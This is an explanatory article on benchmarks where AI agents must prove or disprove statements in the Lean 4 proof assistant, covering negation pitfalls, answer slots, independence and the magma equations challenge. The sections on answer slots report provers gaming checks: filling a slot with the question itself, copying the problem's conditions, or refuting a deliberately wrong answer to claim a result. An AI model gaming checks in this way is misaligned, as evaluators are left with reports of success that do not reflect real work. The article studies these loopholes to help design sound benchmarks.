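# Benchmarks in which AI agents must prove or disprove properties in a formal proof assistant

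## Proof assistants and the task set to the agent

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. It checks every proof mechanically, down to the rules of logic. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to confirm long arguments, and engineers use them to prove that a program does what its designers intended. AI researchers use them to test language models because a wrong proof in Lean normally fails to compile, whereas a model can write a fluent but wrong proof in English that someone has to read closely to find the mistake.

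These benchmarks set tasks for an AI agent, which is a language model inside a program (the harness) that lets it run tools, see the results and try again. Each task states a precise property, such as that an equation has no solutions or that a sorting function always returns a sorted list. In a prove-only task, the agent must submit a machine-checked proof of the property. In a prove-or-disprove task, it must submit such a proof of either the property or its negation, without being told which can be proved. Most current benchmarks use the proof assistant Lean 4, so the examples are in Lean 4.

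### Statement and proof

Mathematicians say "theorem" both for a claim and for a claim with its proof. Lean keeps the two apart. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has spent years formalizing mathematics, explains the difference with a small example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). With a new name and slightly different notation, it is this definition:

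```lean
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The first line introduces the name `FermatClaim` for something of type `Prop`, Lean's type for statements. The second line gives the statement itself: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean compiles it, which shows only that it is well formed, since Lean also compiles false statements.

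Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as a value of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q. A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n). Lean defines "not P" as "P implies `False`", where `False` is a statement with no proof, so a disproof of P is a function that would turn a proof of P into a proof of `False`. Similarly, x ≠ y means that x = y implies `False`. To check a proof, a computer checks that the value has the right type, which requires no judgment about the mathematics.

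### Tactics, elaboration and the kernel

People and agents almost always build these values piece by piece with short commands called tactics, rather than writing them by hand. The tactic `intro` turns the next "for all" or "if" into a named assumption, and `norm_num` settles arithmetic with concrete numbers. After each tactic, Lean can display the proof state, which consists of the assumptions so far and the remaining goals.

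Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the steps Lean takes to check a file. Lean first parses the text, then elaborates it, translating the compact language that people write into a much simpler core language with every detail explicit. In `a ^ n + b ^ n`, for example, the elaborator must determine that the plus sign means addition of natural numbers rather than, say, real numbers or matrices. The elaborator also runs the tactics, and the result is a complete proof term in the core language. Finally, the kernel, a small type checker written in C++, checks that term and accepts or rejects it.

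Soundness depends on the kernel, so it matters that the kernel is small. Tactics can be large and complex, but according to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel still checks whatever term the tactic builds. Rocq works the same way, and its manual calls this principle the de Bruijn criterion, which says that the code one must trust should be small and well delimited, however complex the rest becomes. This is convenient for a benchmark, because the agent can use any method to find a proof, even one that nobody understands, and the check stays the same.

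### Gaps, axioms and the library

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing part of a proof. A file containing `sorry` compiles with a warning, so an author can test the outline of an argument before filling in the parts. `sorry` uses an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove any statement.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary proofs use at most three standard axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` merges related objects into one, as when clock arithmetic treats 1 and 13 as the same hour. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one, and is needed for ordinary reasoning by "either P or not P". Users can add other axioms, but a bad one can make false statements provable. In an example from Lean's *Axioms*, declaring `False` as an axiom allows a one-line proof of 2 = 5. The command `#print axioms`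 lists every axiom that a proof uses, directly or through the results it cites, so it reveals a `sorry` even several files away. A compiled file can fail to be a proof in other ways too, so a benchmark needs a stricter acceptance check than a clean compile.

Benchmark problems are usually stated using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main community library, and solutions usually rely on its theorems. An agent therefore needs to know the library, or be able to search it, as well as know the mathematics. Mathlib passed 2 million lines of code in October 2025 (van Doorn, 2025, *2 million*). Rothgang, in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically.

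### The file and the loop

Reduced to essentials, a prove-only task built on the definition above would reach the agent like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem challenge : FermatClaim := by
  sorry
```

The file loads the library and contains a definition and the statement the agent must prove, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The agent must replace `sorry` with a proof without changing anything else.

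Real benchmarks supplement such a file with other files and a program that checks the proof. Lean Eval is a public benchmark and leaderboard that the Lean project launched in June 2026. Its problems are hard but usually not open, and proofs are scored only on correctness, not elegance. The agent gets a folder for each problem. `Challenge.lean` holds the statement, which the agent must not edit. The agent writes its own work in `Submission.lean` and can add as many helper files as it wants. The command `lake test` runs comparator, a program that rebuilds the submission in a sandbox and compares what it proves with the fixed statement. A problem counts as solved if and only if comparator accepts the submission.

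The agent works in a loop. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple version in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*. A language model reads the file and proposes a proof, which the harness compiles. If compilation fails, the harness returns the error messages to the model. If the code compiles but still contains a `sorry`, the harness returns the goal still open at that point, so the model can build a long proof in stages. Once the code compiles without gaps or extra axioms, a second model checks that the statement is unchanged and looks for tricks. The first model keeps notes between rounds on what it has tried, and the harness stops after fifty rounds without success.

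Error messages vary in how much they help the agent. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes superficial errors, such as "unexpected token", which means Lean could not read the text, from semantic errors, such as "type mismatch", which means Lean could read the text but some piece of it proves the wrong thing. An agent can repair a superficial error by correcting its syntax, but a semantic error may mean that the whole approach is wrong.

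Feedback greatly improves results. Requena and colleagues tested several models on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a set of formal statements from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. With twenty independent attempts at each problem and no feedback, every model solved around 5%. In the feedback loop, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 54.7% of the full benchmark in single runs of up to fifty rounds. The two figures come from different problem sets and settings, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly what the loop adds. But in separate tests of each component, revising a proof after seeing the errors helped more than anything else in the design.

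### One missing condition

The statement in the file above is false, so no agent can solve the task without finding a bug in Lean. In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include 0, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides of the equation are 0.

An agent that sets out to prove the statement can discover this on the way. Suppose it splits the problem into cases and begins with a = 0. The term aⁿ vanishes, and the remaining goal is bⁿ ≠ cⁿ, with nothing in the assumptions to stop b and c from being equal. That goal is hopeless, and the way in which it is hopeless hands the agent a counterexample. In a prove-only task the discovery earns nothing. If the task accepts a disproof, three lines finish it:

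```lean
theorem disproof : ¬ FermatClaim := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The goal is "not `FermatClaim`", that is, "`FermatClaim` implies `False`". The tactic `intro h` assumes the claim and names the assumption `h`. Since the claim begins with "for all", `h` is a function, and the last line applies it to the values 0, 0, 0 and 3 for a, b, c and n. `h` also takes a proof that 3 ≤ 3, which the first `norm_num` supplies. The result is a proof that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³. By the definition of ≠, this is also a function, which takes a proof that the two sides are equal and returns a proof of `False`. The second `norm_num` proves that they are equal, which completes the disproof.

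If the agent had written 2 for the exponent, `h` would have required a proof of 3 ≤ 2. The first `norm_num` would have failed, and the compiler would have reported an error there. The agent would then have changed the one digit and compiled again.

Now put in the condition that Fermat took for granted:

```lean
def FermatPositive : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 3 ≤ n →
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
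```

The old disproof no longer works, because `h` now requires a proof of 0 < 0 after the four numbers. Adding only 0 < c would leave the statement false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Requiring a and b to be positive is enough to fix the statement, so the condition on c is redundant. Mathlib's version, `FermatLastTheorem`, requires nonzero numbers instead of positive ones, which is equivalent for natural numbers.

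The new statement is true. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, more than 350 years after Fermat wrote the claim in a margin. The first complete formal proof came in August 2026 from a team of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, it took them 11 days and about six billion tokens of output. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib, and uses only the three standard axioms. According to a companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, it contains 29,511 theorems, and about 2.5 million of its lines are generated boilerplate. The earlier statement differs from this one by only a few symbols, but its disproof takes three lines.

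So you can tell almost nothing about a task's difficulty from the length of its statement, and a small oversight in the statement can make a very hard problem trivial or, if the task accepts only a proof, impossible. Confusing "positive integer" with ℕ is a common type of oversight, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists it among the defects it describes. The correct version is a current benchmark task. Lean's *Fermat's Last Theorem* page in Lean Eval shows a single line with Mathlib's statement and a `sorry` where the proof should go.

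### From proving to settling

For years nearly all benchmarks of this type were prove-only. The most influential, miniF2F (2021), has 488 problems drawn from mathematical competitions, and PutnamBench followed in 2024 with harder ones. Both now do little to distinguish strong systems. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, saturated miniF2F while still at 56% on PutnamBench, according to Requena and colleagues, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five provers that had each solved all 672 of PutnamBench's Lean problems by September 2026. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) names two agents that solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, and Li, Zhu and Ren (2026) describe a third in *MerLean-Prover*. That third agent proved only 10 of 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, so harder prove-only sets could still challenge strong provers in the spring of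 2026. A prove-only task also signals that the statement is true, or at least that its author believed so, which lets the agent put all its effort into finding a proof. This hint is sometimes wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports 16 miniF2F problems that had no proof as written, and an agent that noticed could get no credit for reporting it. Outside benchmarks, a mathematician with a new conjecture often does not know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and neither does an engineer with a program that may have a bug. Claude's agents faced this problem in the Fermat project, where they had to invent thousands of intermediate statements. Before any agent tried to prove one, others usually checked whether it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early.

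## How a task can ask for a proof or a disproof

Suppose a designer wants an agent to settle Fermat's claim one way or the other. The obvious approach is to ask for a proof that the claim is either true or false, but such a task is worthless:

```lean
theorem either_way : FermatPositive ∨ ¬ FermatPositive :=
  Classical.em _
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", and `Classical.em` is Lean's name for the law that either a statement or its negation holds. This one line works for any statement and doesn't show which half is true, so the agent has to choose one side and prove it. A correct guess without a proof gets no credit, unlike on a multiple-choice test.

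Benchmarks can ask for a proof or a disproof in several ways. The agent can write the negation itself and submit it under an agreed name. A judge program can generate the proposition that matches the agent's answer, as in a challenge about equations for algebraic structures called magmas. Or the statement can contain a blank, called an answer slot, which the agent fills with a number, a set or a truth value before proving the completed statement.

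### Negating the whole statement

Here is a false claim about prime numbers:

```lean
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) : Odd p := by
  sorry
```

The number 2 is prime and even. The parameter `p` and the hypothesis `hp` come before the final colon, but they are part of the claim, which in full is "for every natural number p, if p is prime, then p is odd". A disproof has to deny all of it:

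```lean
theorem odd_of_prime.disproof :
    ¬ ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → Odd p := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h 2 Nat.prime_two) (by decide)
```

As in the disproof of `FermatClaim`, the last line applies `h` to a counterexample, which gives a proof that 2 is odd. The tactic `decide` proves by computation that 2 is not odd, and `absurd` combines the two proofs into a proof of `False`.

The negation of "for all n, if H(n) then P(n)" is equivalent to "some n satisfies H(n) and not P(n)". If such an n exists, applying the original claim to it gives P(n), which contradicts not P(n). Conversely, if no such n exists, then P(n) cannot fail for any n that satisfies H, so the original claim holds. This direction relies on `Classical.em`.

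A common mistake is to leave the parameters where they are and negate only the conclusion. Here that gives "for every p, if p is prime, then p is not odd", which is also false because 3 is an odd prime. A benchmark that offered it as the alternative would give the agent two false statements and no way to score. The table compares the two versions of the negation in every possible case.

| Case | Original claim | Whole statement negated | Only the conclusion negated |
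|---|---|---|---|
| No n satisfies H | true | false | true |
| Some n satisfy H, and P holds for all of them | true | false | false |
| Some n satisfy H, and P holds for some but not all of them | false | true | false |
| Some n satisfy H, and P holds for none of them | false | true | true |

As long as something satisfies H, negating only the conclusion makes a stronger claim than the true negation, so an agent may be unable to prove it even though the original is false. If nothing satisfies H, the result is worse:

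```lean
theorem is_five (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)

theorem not_five (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n ≠ 5 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is below 0, so the hypothesis `h` is contradictory and anything follows from it. Both theorems compile with the same proof. If a benchmark treated `not_five` as the disproof of `is_five`, two agents could give opposite answers and both get full marks. Proving the true negation of `is_five` would require a natural number below 0, so nobody can do it. If the benchmark negates the whole statement instead, an agent that proves both sides has found an inconsistency in Lean.

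### Structures and universe levels

Some hypotheses are easy to overlook when negating a claim. In the claim "multiplication in a group is commutative", Lean's notation `[Group G]` means that G has the operations and laws of a group. The square brackets tell Lean to find this structure automatically, through type classes. The claim is false, and the group of shuffles of three objects is a counterexample, because the order of two shuffles can change the result. To use this counterexample, the agent must be free to choose G, so both G and `[Group G]` belong inside the negation. If they are left outside, the agent must instead prove that no group is commutative, which is false because the group with one element is commutative.

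Universe levels cause a subtler problem. Lean sorts types into numbered levels to avoid paradoxes like the "set of all sets". The type of natural numbers is at level 0, the collection of all level-0 types is at level 1, and so on. Many library theorems hold for an arbitrary level u, but Lean has no way to write "for some u" inside a statement. A theorem with a free u is in effect a family of theorems, one for each level, so a counterexample at any one level refutes it. But putting "not" in front gives another statement with a free u, and proving that statement requires refuting the claim at every level.

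Usually the agent can get around this by copying its counterexample to higher levels with a Lean construction called `ULift`. An occasional exception is a claim like "every type at level u has the same size as some type at level 0". This is trivially true at level 0 but false at level 1, because the collection of all level-0 types is too large. An agent can therefore prove neither the claim nor its negation for an arbitrary u, even though the failure at level 1 shows that the claim doesn't hold at every level.

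### Who writes the negation

Comparator, the program that checks submissions to Lean Eval, accepts a theorem only if its name, universe parameters and statement match the challenge exactly. An agent can therefore submit a negation only if the challenge already contains it. Olšák (2026) suggested two workarounds in *Checking disproofs with comparator*, on Lean's chat forum. A small program could add the negation to the challenge file as a second theorem, which handles everything except universe levels. Or the file could assume the original statement as an axiom and ask for a proof of `False`. This also handles universe levels, because the agent can use the axiom at any level, but the acceptance check would have to allow the extra axiom.

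Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, turned down a disproof option. He wants comparator to give an unambiguous yes or no, and recommended writing the challenge with a "not" in front instead. In the same discussion, Eric Wieser suggested as a compromise that the program return a different code when a submission proves the negation. That would keep the meaning clear and spare the designer from writing two challenges.

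Software can also do the whole job for the agent. Axiom Math's *disprove* tool generates a theorem's negation and tries to prove it with automatic tactics and a random search for counterexamples. It reports that 2 = 3 is false, but for 1 = 1 it reports only that it failed to prove the negation. It could report the same failure for a false statement whose negation is too hard for it to prove. *Lean Disprove* describes a similar command for coding agents that finds a counterexample and then builds a proof of the negation suited to the statement's form.

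### h1 and the option to disprove

In *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a simple harness from Meta and several universities, the agent writes the negation itself. The harness runs the usual loop of editing and compiling until the model submits a file. An external validator, SafeVerify, then checks the file. Moalla and colleagues chose SafeVerify partly because it accepts disproofs. If it rejects the file, a second model summarizes what happened and the first continues from there.

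To submit a disproof, the agent adds `.disproof` to the theorem's name and negates the statement in one of two forms. The preferred form puts "not" in front of the entire original statement, including every parameter, type class and hypothesis. The alternative pushes the "not" inward, so that "not every prime is odd" becomes "some prime is not odd". This is often easier to read, but there can be several ways to write it, and the agent has to produce the exact version that the validator accepts. For instance, "not a ≤ b" can also be written as "b < a". If the validator reports a mismatch, the instructions tell the agent to switch to the preferred form.

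The instructions also restrict when the agent may switch from proving a statement to disproving it. It needs a concrete counterexample that it can check in Lean, or a rigorous proof of the negation. It must not switch because the proof is hard, because the problem is famous and open, or because it vaguely remembers a result from the literature. "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" is labeled a fallacy in the prompt. Lean's kernel would reject a bad disproof anyway, so the rule mainly keeps the agent from using up its budget looking for a disproof that doesn't exist.

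But the rule favors proofs. The model that writes the summaries is told in its prompt that every theorem "is meant to be proved" and that it should not pass on plans for a disproof based on a hunch. Its summary could easily leave out a correct but unfinished disproof.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam, and all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. With GPT-5.5, it solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems in single runs. These established benchmarks consist almost entirely of statements that their authors believed to be true, so they hardly test whether h1 can choose correctly between proving and disproving a statement.

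A better test is the 236 open targets that Moalla and colleagues selected from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of research-level statements. h1 settled eight of them, all by proof, two of them only after the researchers had repaired the statement. It also produced several short disproofs, but these exposed mistakes in the formal statements rather than settling the conjectures. The formal version of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, for example, lacked a hypothesis that excludes certain pathological spaces.

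The eight results don't establish that real conjectures are rarely false or that agents can't refute them, because the sample is small and the prompts favoured proofs. The same collection contains a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that after a counterexample was announced, a formal proof confirmed that it disproves the statement already in the collection.

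### Answer slots

Many problems ask for a number or a set rather than a yes or no. A task can express this with two gaps, one for the answer and one for the proof:

```lean
def rootsAnswer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem roots : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = rootsAnswer := by
  sorry
```

The agent should replace the first `sorry` with the set {−2, 2} and the second with a proof that these are exactly the real numbers whose square is 4. Formal Conjectures now uses this layout for such questions and labels the theorem as a question.

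A task should declare the type of its answer in advance, because otherwise the answer can change the meaning of the question. If a file contained only the equation `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, Lean would infer the type of the numbers from the answer. An agent could fill the gap with the rational number 1, or with the natural number 0, because division of natural numbers rounds down, making 1 / 2 equal to 0.

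For yes-or-no questions, Formal Conjectures originally used a slot too. The statement was "P if and only if [answer]", and the agent filled in `True` or `False`. This format makes it easy to make the mistake from the table above. Suppose the question is whether P(n) holds for every n, and the author makes n a parameter of the theorem, outside the "if and only if". Answering `False` then means proving that P(n) fails for every n. If P holds for some numbers and fails for others, neither answer can be proved. The maintainers have since dropped this slot, partly to avoid such errors and partly to simplify checking with tools like comparator. The file now states P directly, and a solver can prove either P or its negation.

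A validator also needs a rule for which parts of the file the agent may change. *SafeVerify* lets a submission change the body of any definition that depends on `sorry`, which allows an agent to fill a slot. But if a finished definition g uses a definition f that contains a slot, g also depends on `sorry`, so the agent may rewrite g too. A designer can protect g by making it take f as an input instead.

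### Answers that repeat the question

The bigger problem is that an agent can fill a slot with the question itself:

```lean
def rootsAnswer : Set ℝ := {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4}

theorem roots : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = rootsAnswer := rfl
```

The tactic-free proof `rfl` means that both sides are the same by definition. The kernel correctly accepts it because both sides are the set of numbers whose square is 4.

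A narrower type does not prevent this. If a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, the agent can answer "the smallest number with that property", which Lean can express as a natural number. It then only has to prove that at least one such number exists. Even if the answer must be true or false, Lean's classical axioms let the agent define it as "true if P holds, and false otherwise".

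Lean cannot distinguish useful answers from useless ones, as *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges, so a person or another program has to. Human inspection works but is slow. For numerical answers, a checker could require an explicit numeral, and Olšák proposed a hook for such a test in comparator. Böving declined because he worried that people would misuse custom checks and then blame comparator for accepting nonsense. If the designer already knows the answer, a program can compare the submitted answer with it, although the program may have to recognize the same set or formula in different forms.

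Moalla and colleagues mostly removed the answer slots from their open problems. Where the literature proposes a value, they put it into the statement. For example, one problem from quantum theory asks how many "mutually unbiased bases" (measurement settings that reveal nothing about each other) exist in dimension six, and their version states the conjectured answer, three. They excluded problems where removing the slot would have destroyed the question. They also point out that if a problem has a slot and allows disproofs, an agent could fill the slot with a wrong answer, refute it, and claim to have settled the problem.

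### What hiding the answer did to scores

For years, most benchmarks avoided slots by putting the answer into the statement, so the agent only had to prove it. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Easy Mode" and uses "Hard Mode" for tasks where the agent has to find the answer itself. PutnamBench already offered both versions. Liu and colleagues created Hard Mode versions of miniF2F and of FIMO, a set of 149 problems from Olympiad shortlists. Two experts worked independently on each problem.

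Easy Mode can weaken a problem as well as give away its answer. A 1962 Olympiad problem is to find all real numbers that satisfy a certain inequality. In the usual formal version, the agent proves that every solution lies in a given interval, but not that every number in the interval is a solution. In the Hard Mode version, the agent must fill in a set and prove that it equals the set of solutions, which requires proving both directions.

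Liu and colleagues then measured the effect on Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-weight model that writes Lean proofs, in two setups. In one, the prover received the Hard Mode statement directly. In the other, which was their own system, a general language model (GPT-OSS-120B) first worked out an answer in ordinary mathematical language and wrote it into the slot, so the prover received what looked like an Easy Mode problem. The table shows how many problems the prover solved in at least one of 32 attempts. CombiBench is a set of combinatorics problems.

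| Benchmark | Problems | Answer shown | Answer hidden, prover alone | Answer hidden, separate model finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 660 | 43 | 23 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| miniF2F | 244 | 215 | 57 | 201 |
| FIMO | 149 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On miniF2F, the prover lost almost three quarters of its solutions when the answer was hidden, and adding a separate model to find the answers restored nearly all of them. Difficulty finding the answers can't explain the drop, since GPT-OSS-120B found every one, perhaps with help from its training data. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to training, because provers had hardly ever seen statements with two gaps. The comparison is imperfect because the new versions also correct about 15 faulty statements in miniF2F and 20 in FIMO, and every set includes problems that have no answer to hide.

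When given an empty slot, the prover often filled it by copying the problem's conditions. The researchers found these cases by hand and excluded them from the table. Their own system never gives the prover an empty slot, so the prover cannot do this.

On harder problems, proving was the bottleneck. GPT-OSS-120B found the right answer to 293 of the 340 PutnamBench problems that ask for one, but the full system proved only 19. Both models date from 2025, and provers have improved greatly since then, so the size of this gap is out of date. A designer should still record answers and proofs separately, because a single success rate would have hidden that the system found most of the answers.

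### Statements that the axioms do not settle

Some statements are independent of a given list of axioms, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove them. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that such statements about numbers exist for any consistent list of axioms that a program can generate and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. The most famous example from ordinary mathematics is the continuum hypothesis, which says that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, cannot settle it if they are consistent. Lean's axioms are somewhat stronger than ZFC, but they don't settle it either. An agent could state the hypothesis in one line of Lean and search forever without finding a proof or a disproof, even though `Classical.em`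 proves that either the hypothesis or its negation is true.

Some statements are certain to have a disproof if they are false, but may have no proof if they are true. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite computation can confirm that. An agent with unlimited time would eventually find the counterexample by checking even numbers in order. If the conjecture is true, an agent looking for a proof might never find one, because one may not exist.

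To accept "independent" as a third answer, a benchmark designer would have to define formulas and proofs as mathematical objects inside Lean, and then state that neither the statement nor its negation has a proof. This extra work is needed because the kernel checks proofs from Lean's axioms, whereas independence is a claim about which proofs exist. Jesse Michael Han and Floris van Doorn formalized the independence of the continuum hypothesis from ZFC this way in an earlier version of Lean. For Lean's own axioms, an agent could at best prove a conditional result, such as "if these axioms are consistent, they do not settle the statement". An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that even one statement has no proof would show that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

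The simplest remedy is to use only statements that someone has already proved or refuted, or that a finite computation can settle. This isn't possible for a benchmark of open problems, but its designer can replace a statement known to be independent with a conditional one, such as "if the continuum hypothesis holds, then…", which may well have a proof. Nobody knows in advance which of the remaining problems have a solution. *Formal Conjectures* plans to let users vote on whether they believe a conjecture to be true, false or independent of ZFC. The votes may help agents choose which problems to attempt, but they don't prove anything. It makes more sense to count how many of these problems an agent settles than to treat the unsettled ones as failures.

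## Searching in both directions: the challenge on magma equations

In each problem of the challenge on magma equations, a solver gets two equations and must prove or disprove that the first implies the second. It therefore has to divide its time between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. The equations are short enough to work through by hand, so it is easy to see what each search can find and where both fail.

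### Magmas and their laws

A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that takes two elements and returns an element of the same set. The operation doesn't have to meet any other conditions, so the order of the inputs and the placement of brackets can matter. The integers with subtraction are a magma. So is the set of rock, paper and scissors, where x ◇ y is the winner if x and y differ, and x ◇ x is x.

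An equational law is an equation that must hold for all values of its variables. Rock, paper, scissors satisfies the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, but subtraction does not. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A countermodel is a magma that satisfies the first law but not the second, and a single countermodel refutes the implication.

In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao started the largest study of such implications, described in *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025). The participants took all 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times, treating two laws as the same if they differ only in variable names or in which side comes first. That gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 possible implications between different laws. By April 2025, volunteers and automated provers had settled all of them, and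 Lean had checked every proof and refutation.

About 37% of the implications are true, but only 10,657 of those needed their own proof. The others follow by chaining known implications, or by swapping the two inputs of every ◇ in a known implication, which gives another true one. Small tables or simple formulas quickly disproved most of the false implications, but perhaps two dozen needed their own constructions. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean to disprove.

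### A false implication and a true one

Georgios Kissas, who entered a solver in the challenge, works through two small examples in *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026). The false one asks whether x ◇ x = x implies x ◇ y = y ◇ x. Rock, paper, scissors satisfies both laws, so it doesn't help. But there is a countermodel with only two elements, 0 and 1, in which x ◇ y is always x:

| Left input | Right input 0 | Right input 1 |
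|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first law holds because 0 ◇ 0 = 0 and 1 ◇ 1 = 1. The second fails because 0 ◇ 1 = 0 but 1 ◇ 0 = 1. In plain Lean, with `op x y` for x ◇ y, the refutation looks like this:

```lean
theorem not_implied :
    ∃ (G : Type) (op : G → G → G),
      (∀ x, op x x = x) ∧ ¬ ∀ x y, op x y = op y x :=
  ⟨Fin 2, fun a _ => a, by decide⟩
```

The last line supplies the set, the operation and the proof. `Fin 2` is the type with elements 0 and 1, and `fun a _ => a` is the operation that returns its first input. The tactic `decide` then checks the table to confirm that the first law holds for every element and that the second fails at least once.

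For the true example, assume the law x ◇ y = x. This is called a projection law, because ◇ simply picks out one of its inputs. It implies the longer law ((x ◇ y) ◇ z) ◇ w = x, and the derivation removes one ◇ at a time:

```lean
theorem implied (G : Type) (op : G → G → G)
    (h : ∀ a b, op a b = a) :
    ∀ x y z w, op (op (op x y) z) w = x := by
  intro x y z w
  calc
    op (op (op x y) z) w = op (op x y) z := h _ _
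    _ = op x y := h _ _
    _ = x := h _ _
```

Finding a derivation is harder when the first law doesn't match any part of the second. Suppose the starting law is x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ w) = x, and the target is still ((x ◇ y) ◇ z) ◇ w = x. No part of the target has the right shape to simplify. The way forward is to apply the starting law to itself:

1. Choose z to be (p ◇ q) ◇ r. Then y ◇ z = y by the starting law, so the starting law becomes x ◇ (y ◇ w) = x.
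2. In this new law, choose w to be p ◇ q. Then y ◇ w = y by the new law, so the new law becomes x ◇ y = x.

That is the projection law, and the three steps above finish the proof. Programs can find such shortcuts by completion, which looks for places where one known law applies inside another and adds the resulting equation to the known laws. Kissas's solver found a proof for this example, and the challenge's judge accepted it.

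### What each search can find

Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1935 that every true implication between laws has a finite derivation. Each step substitutes expressions for variables or replaces part of an expression with an equal one. A program that tries every derivation, shortest first, will therefore eventually prove any true implication, given unlimited time and memory.

The proof of the theorem builds a countermodel whenever there is no derivation. The elements are the expressions themselves, with two expressions merged whenever the first law allows a derivation that they are equal. The resulting magma satisfies the first law. If no derivation connects the two sides of the second law, they remain separate elements, so the second law fails and the implication is false. However, the countermodel can be infinite, so this construction doesn't give a general method for finding finite ones.

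A program can also search for finite countermodels by listing every possible table. There are 16 tables with two elements, 19,683 with three and more than four billion with four, so a full search soon becomes impractical. In principle, though, it eventually finds a finite countermodel if there is one.

Alternating between the two searches settles every true implication and every false one that has a finite countermodel. But some false implications have only infinite countermodels, and on these both searches run forever. Bolan and colleagues found at least 820 such implications in their collection. They could not determine whether two other false implications, which are mirror images of each other, have finite countermodels.

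A law can have a consequence that holds in every finite magma but fails in an infinite one. This can happen because a function from a finite set to itself that reaches every element cannot send two elements to the same place. On the natural numbers, however, halving and rounding down reaches every number but sends both 0 and 1 to 0.

Programs can also test particular infinite magmas, but no program can settle every implication, because the general problem is undecidable. Some false implications must therefore have only infinite countermodels. If every false implication had a finite one, searching for a proof and a finite countermodel in parallel would settle every case.

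### Stage 1: true or false

Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis turned these results into a contest with the SAIR Foundation, which hosts it. Tao announced it in March 2026 in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. In Stage 1, contestants wrote a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes to help cheap language models answer true or false. Without help these models were right about half the time, and early cheat sheets raised this to 55–60%. Contestants could practice on 1,200 public problems, including 200 that the organizers had chosen because they were hard to solve with the obvious strategies.

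In *Less Is More* (2026), contestant Manuel Israel Cázares reports testing more than 40 cheat sheets, mostly on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy on hard problems leveled off between about 60% and 79%. With no cheat sheet, the model scored 59.75% on a set of 400 problems. It answered "true" too often, getting 82.6% of the true implications right but only 38.0% of the false ones.

The best cheat sheet scored 79.25% on those 400 problems, up from 71.8% for an earlier version. Cázares attributes most of the gain to putting one check before the table of counterexamples instead of after it. But on the organizers' benchmark, the improved version scored only 55.5%, slightly below the 56.3% the model scored with no help. The earlier version scored 65.3% there, but only 41.0% on a different hard set.

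Other contestants' scores varied just as much between problem sets. One cheat sheet scored 99.0% on one hard set and 56.3% on another. A second cheat sheet used a decision tree based on five surface features, such as the number of variables, and no algebra. It scored 80.0% on the first of these sets. A true-or-false score can therefore come from patterns in how the organizers selected the problems.

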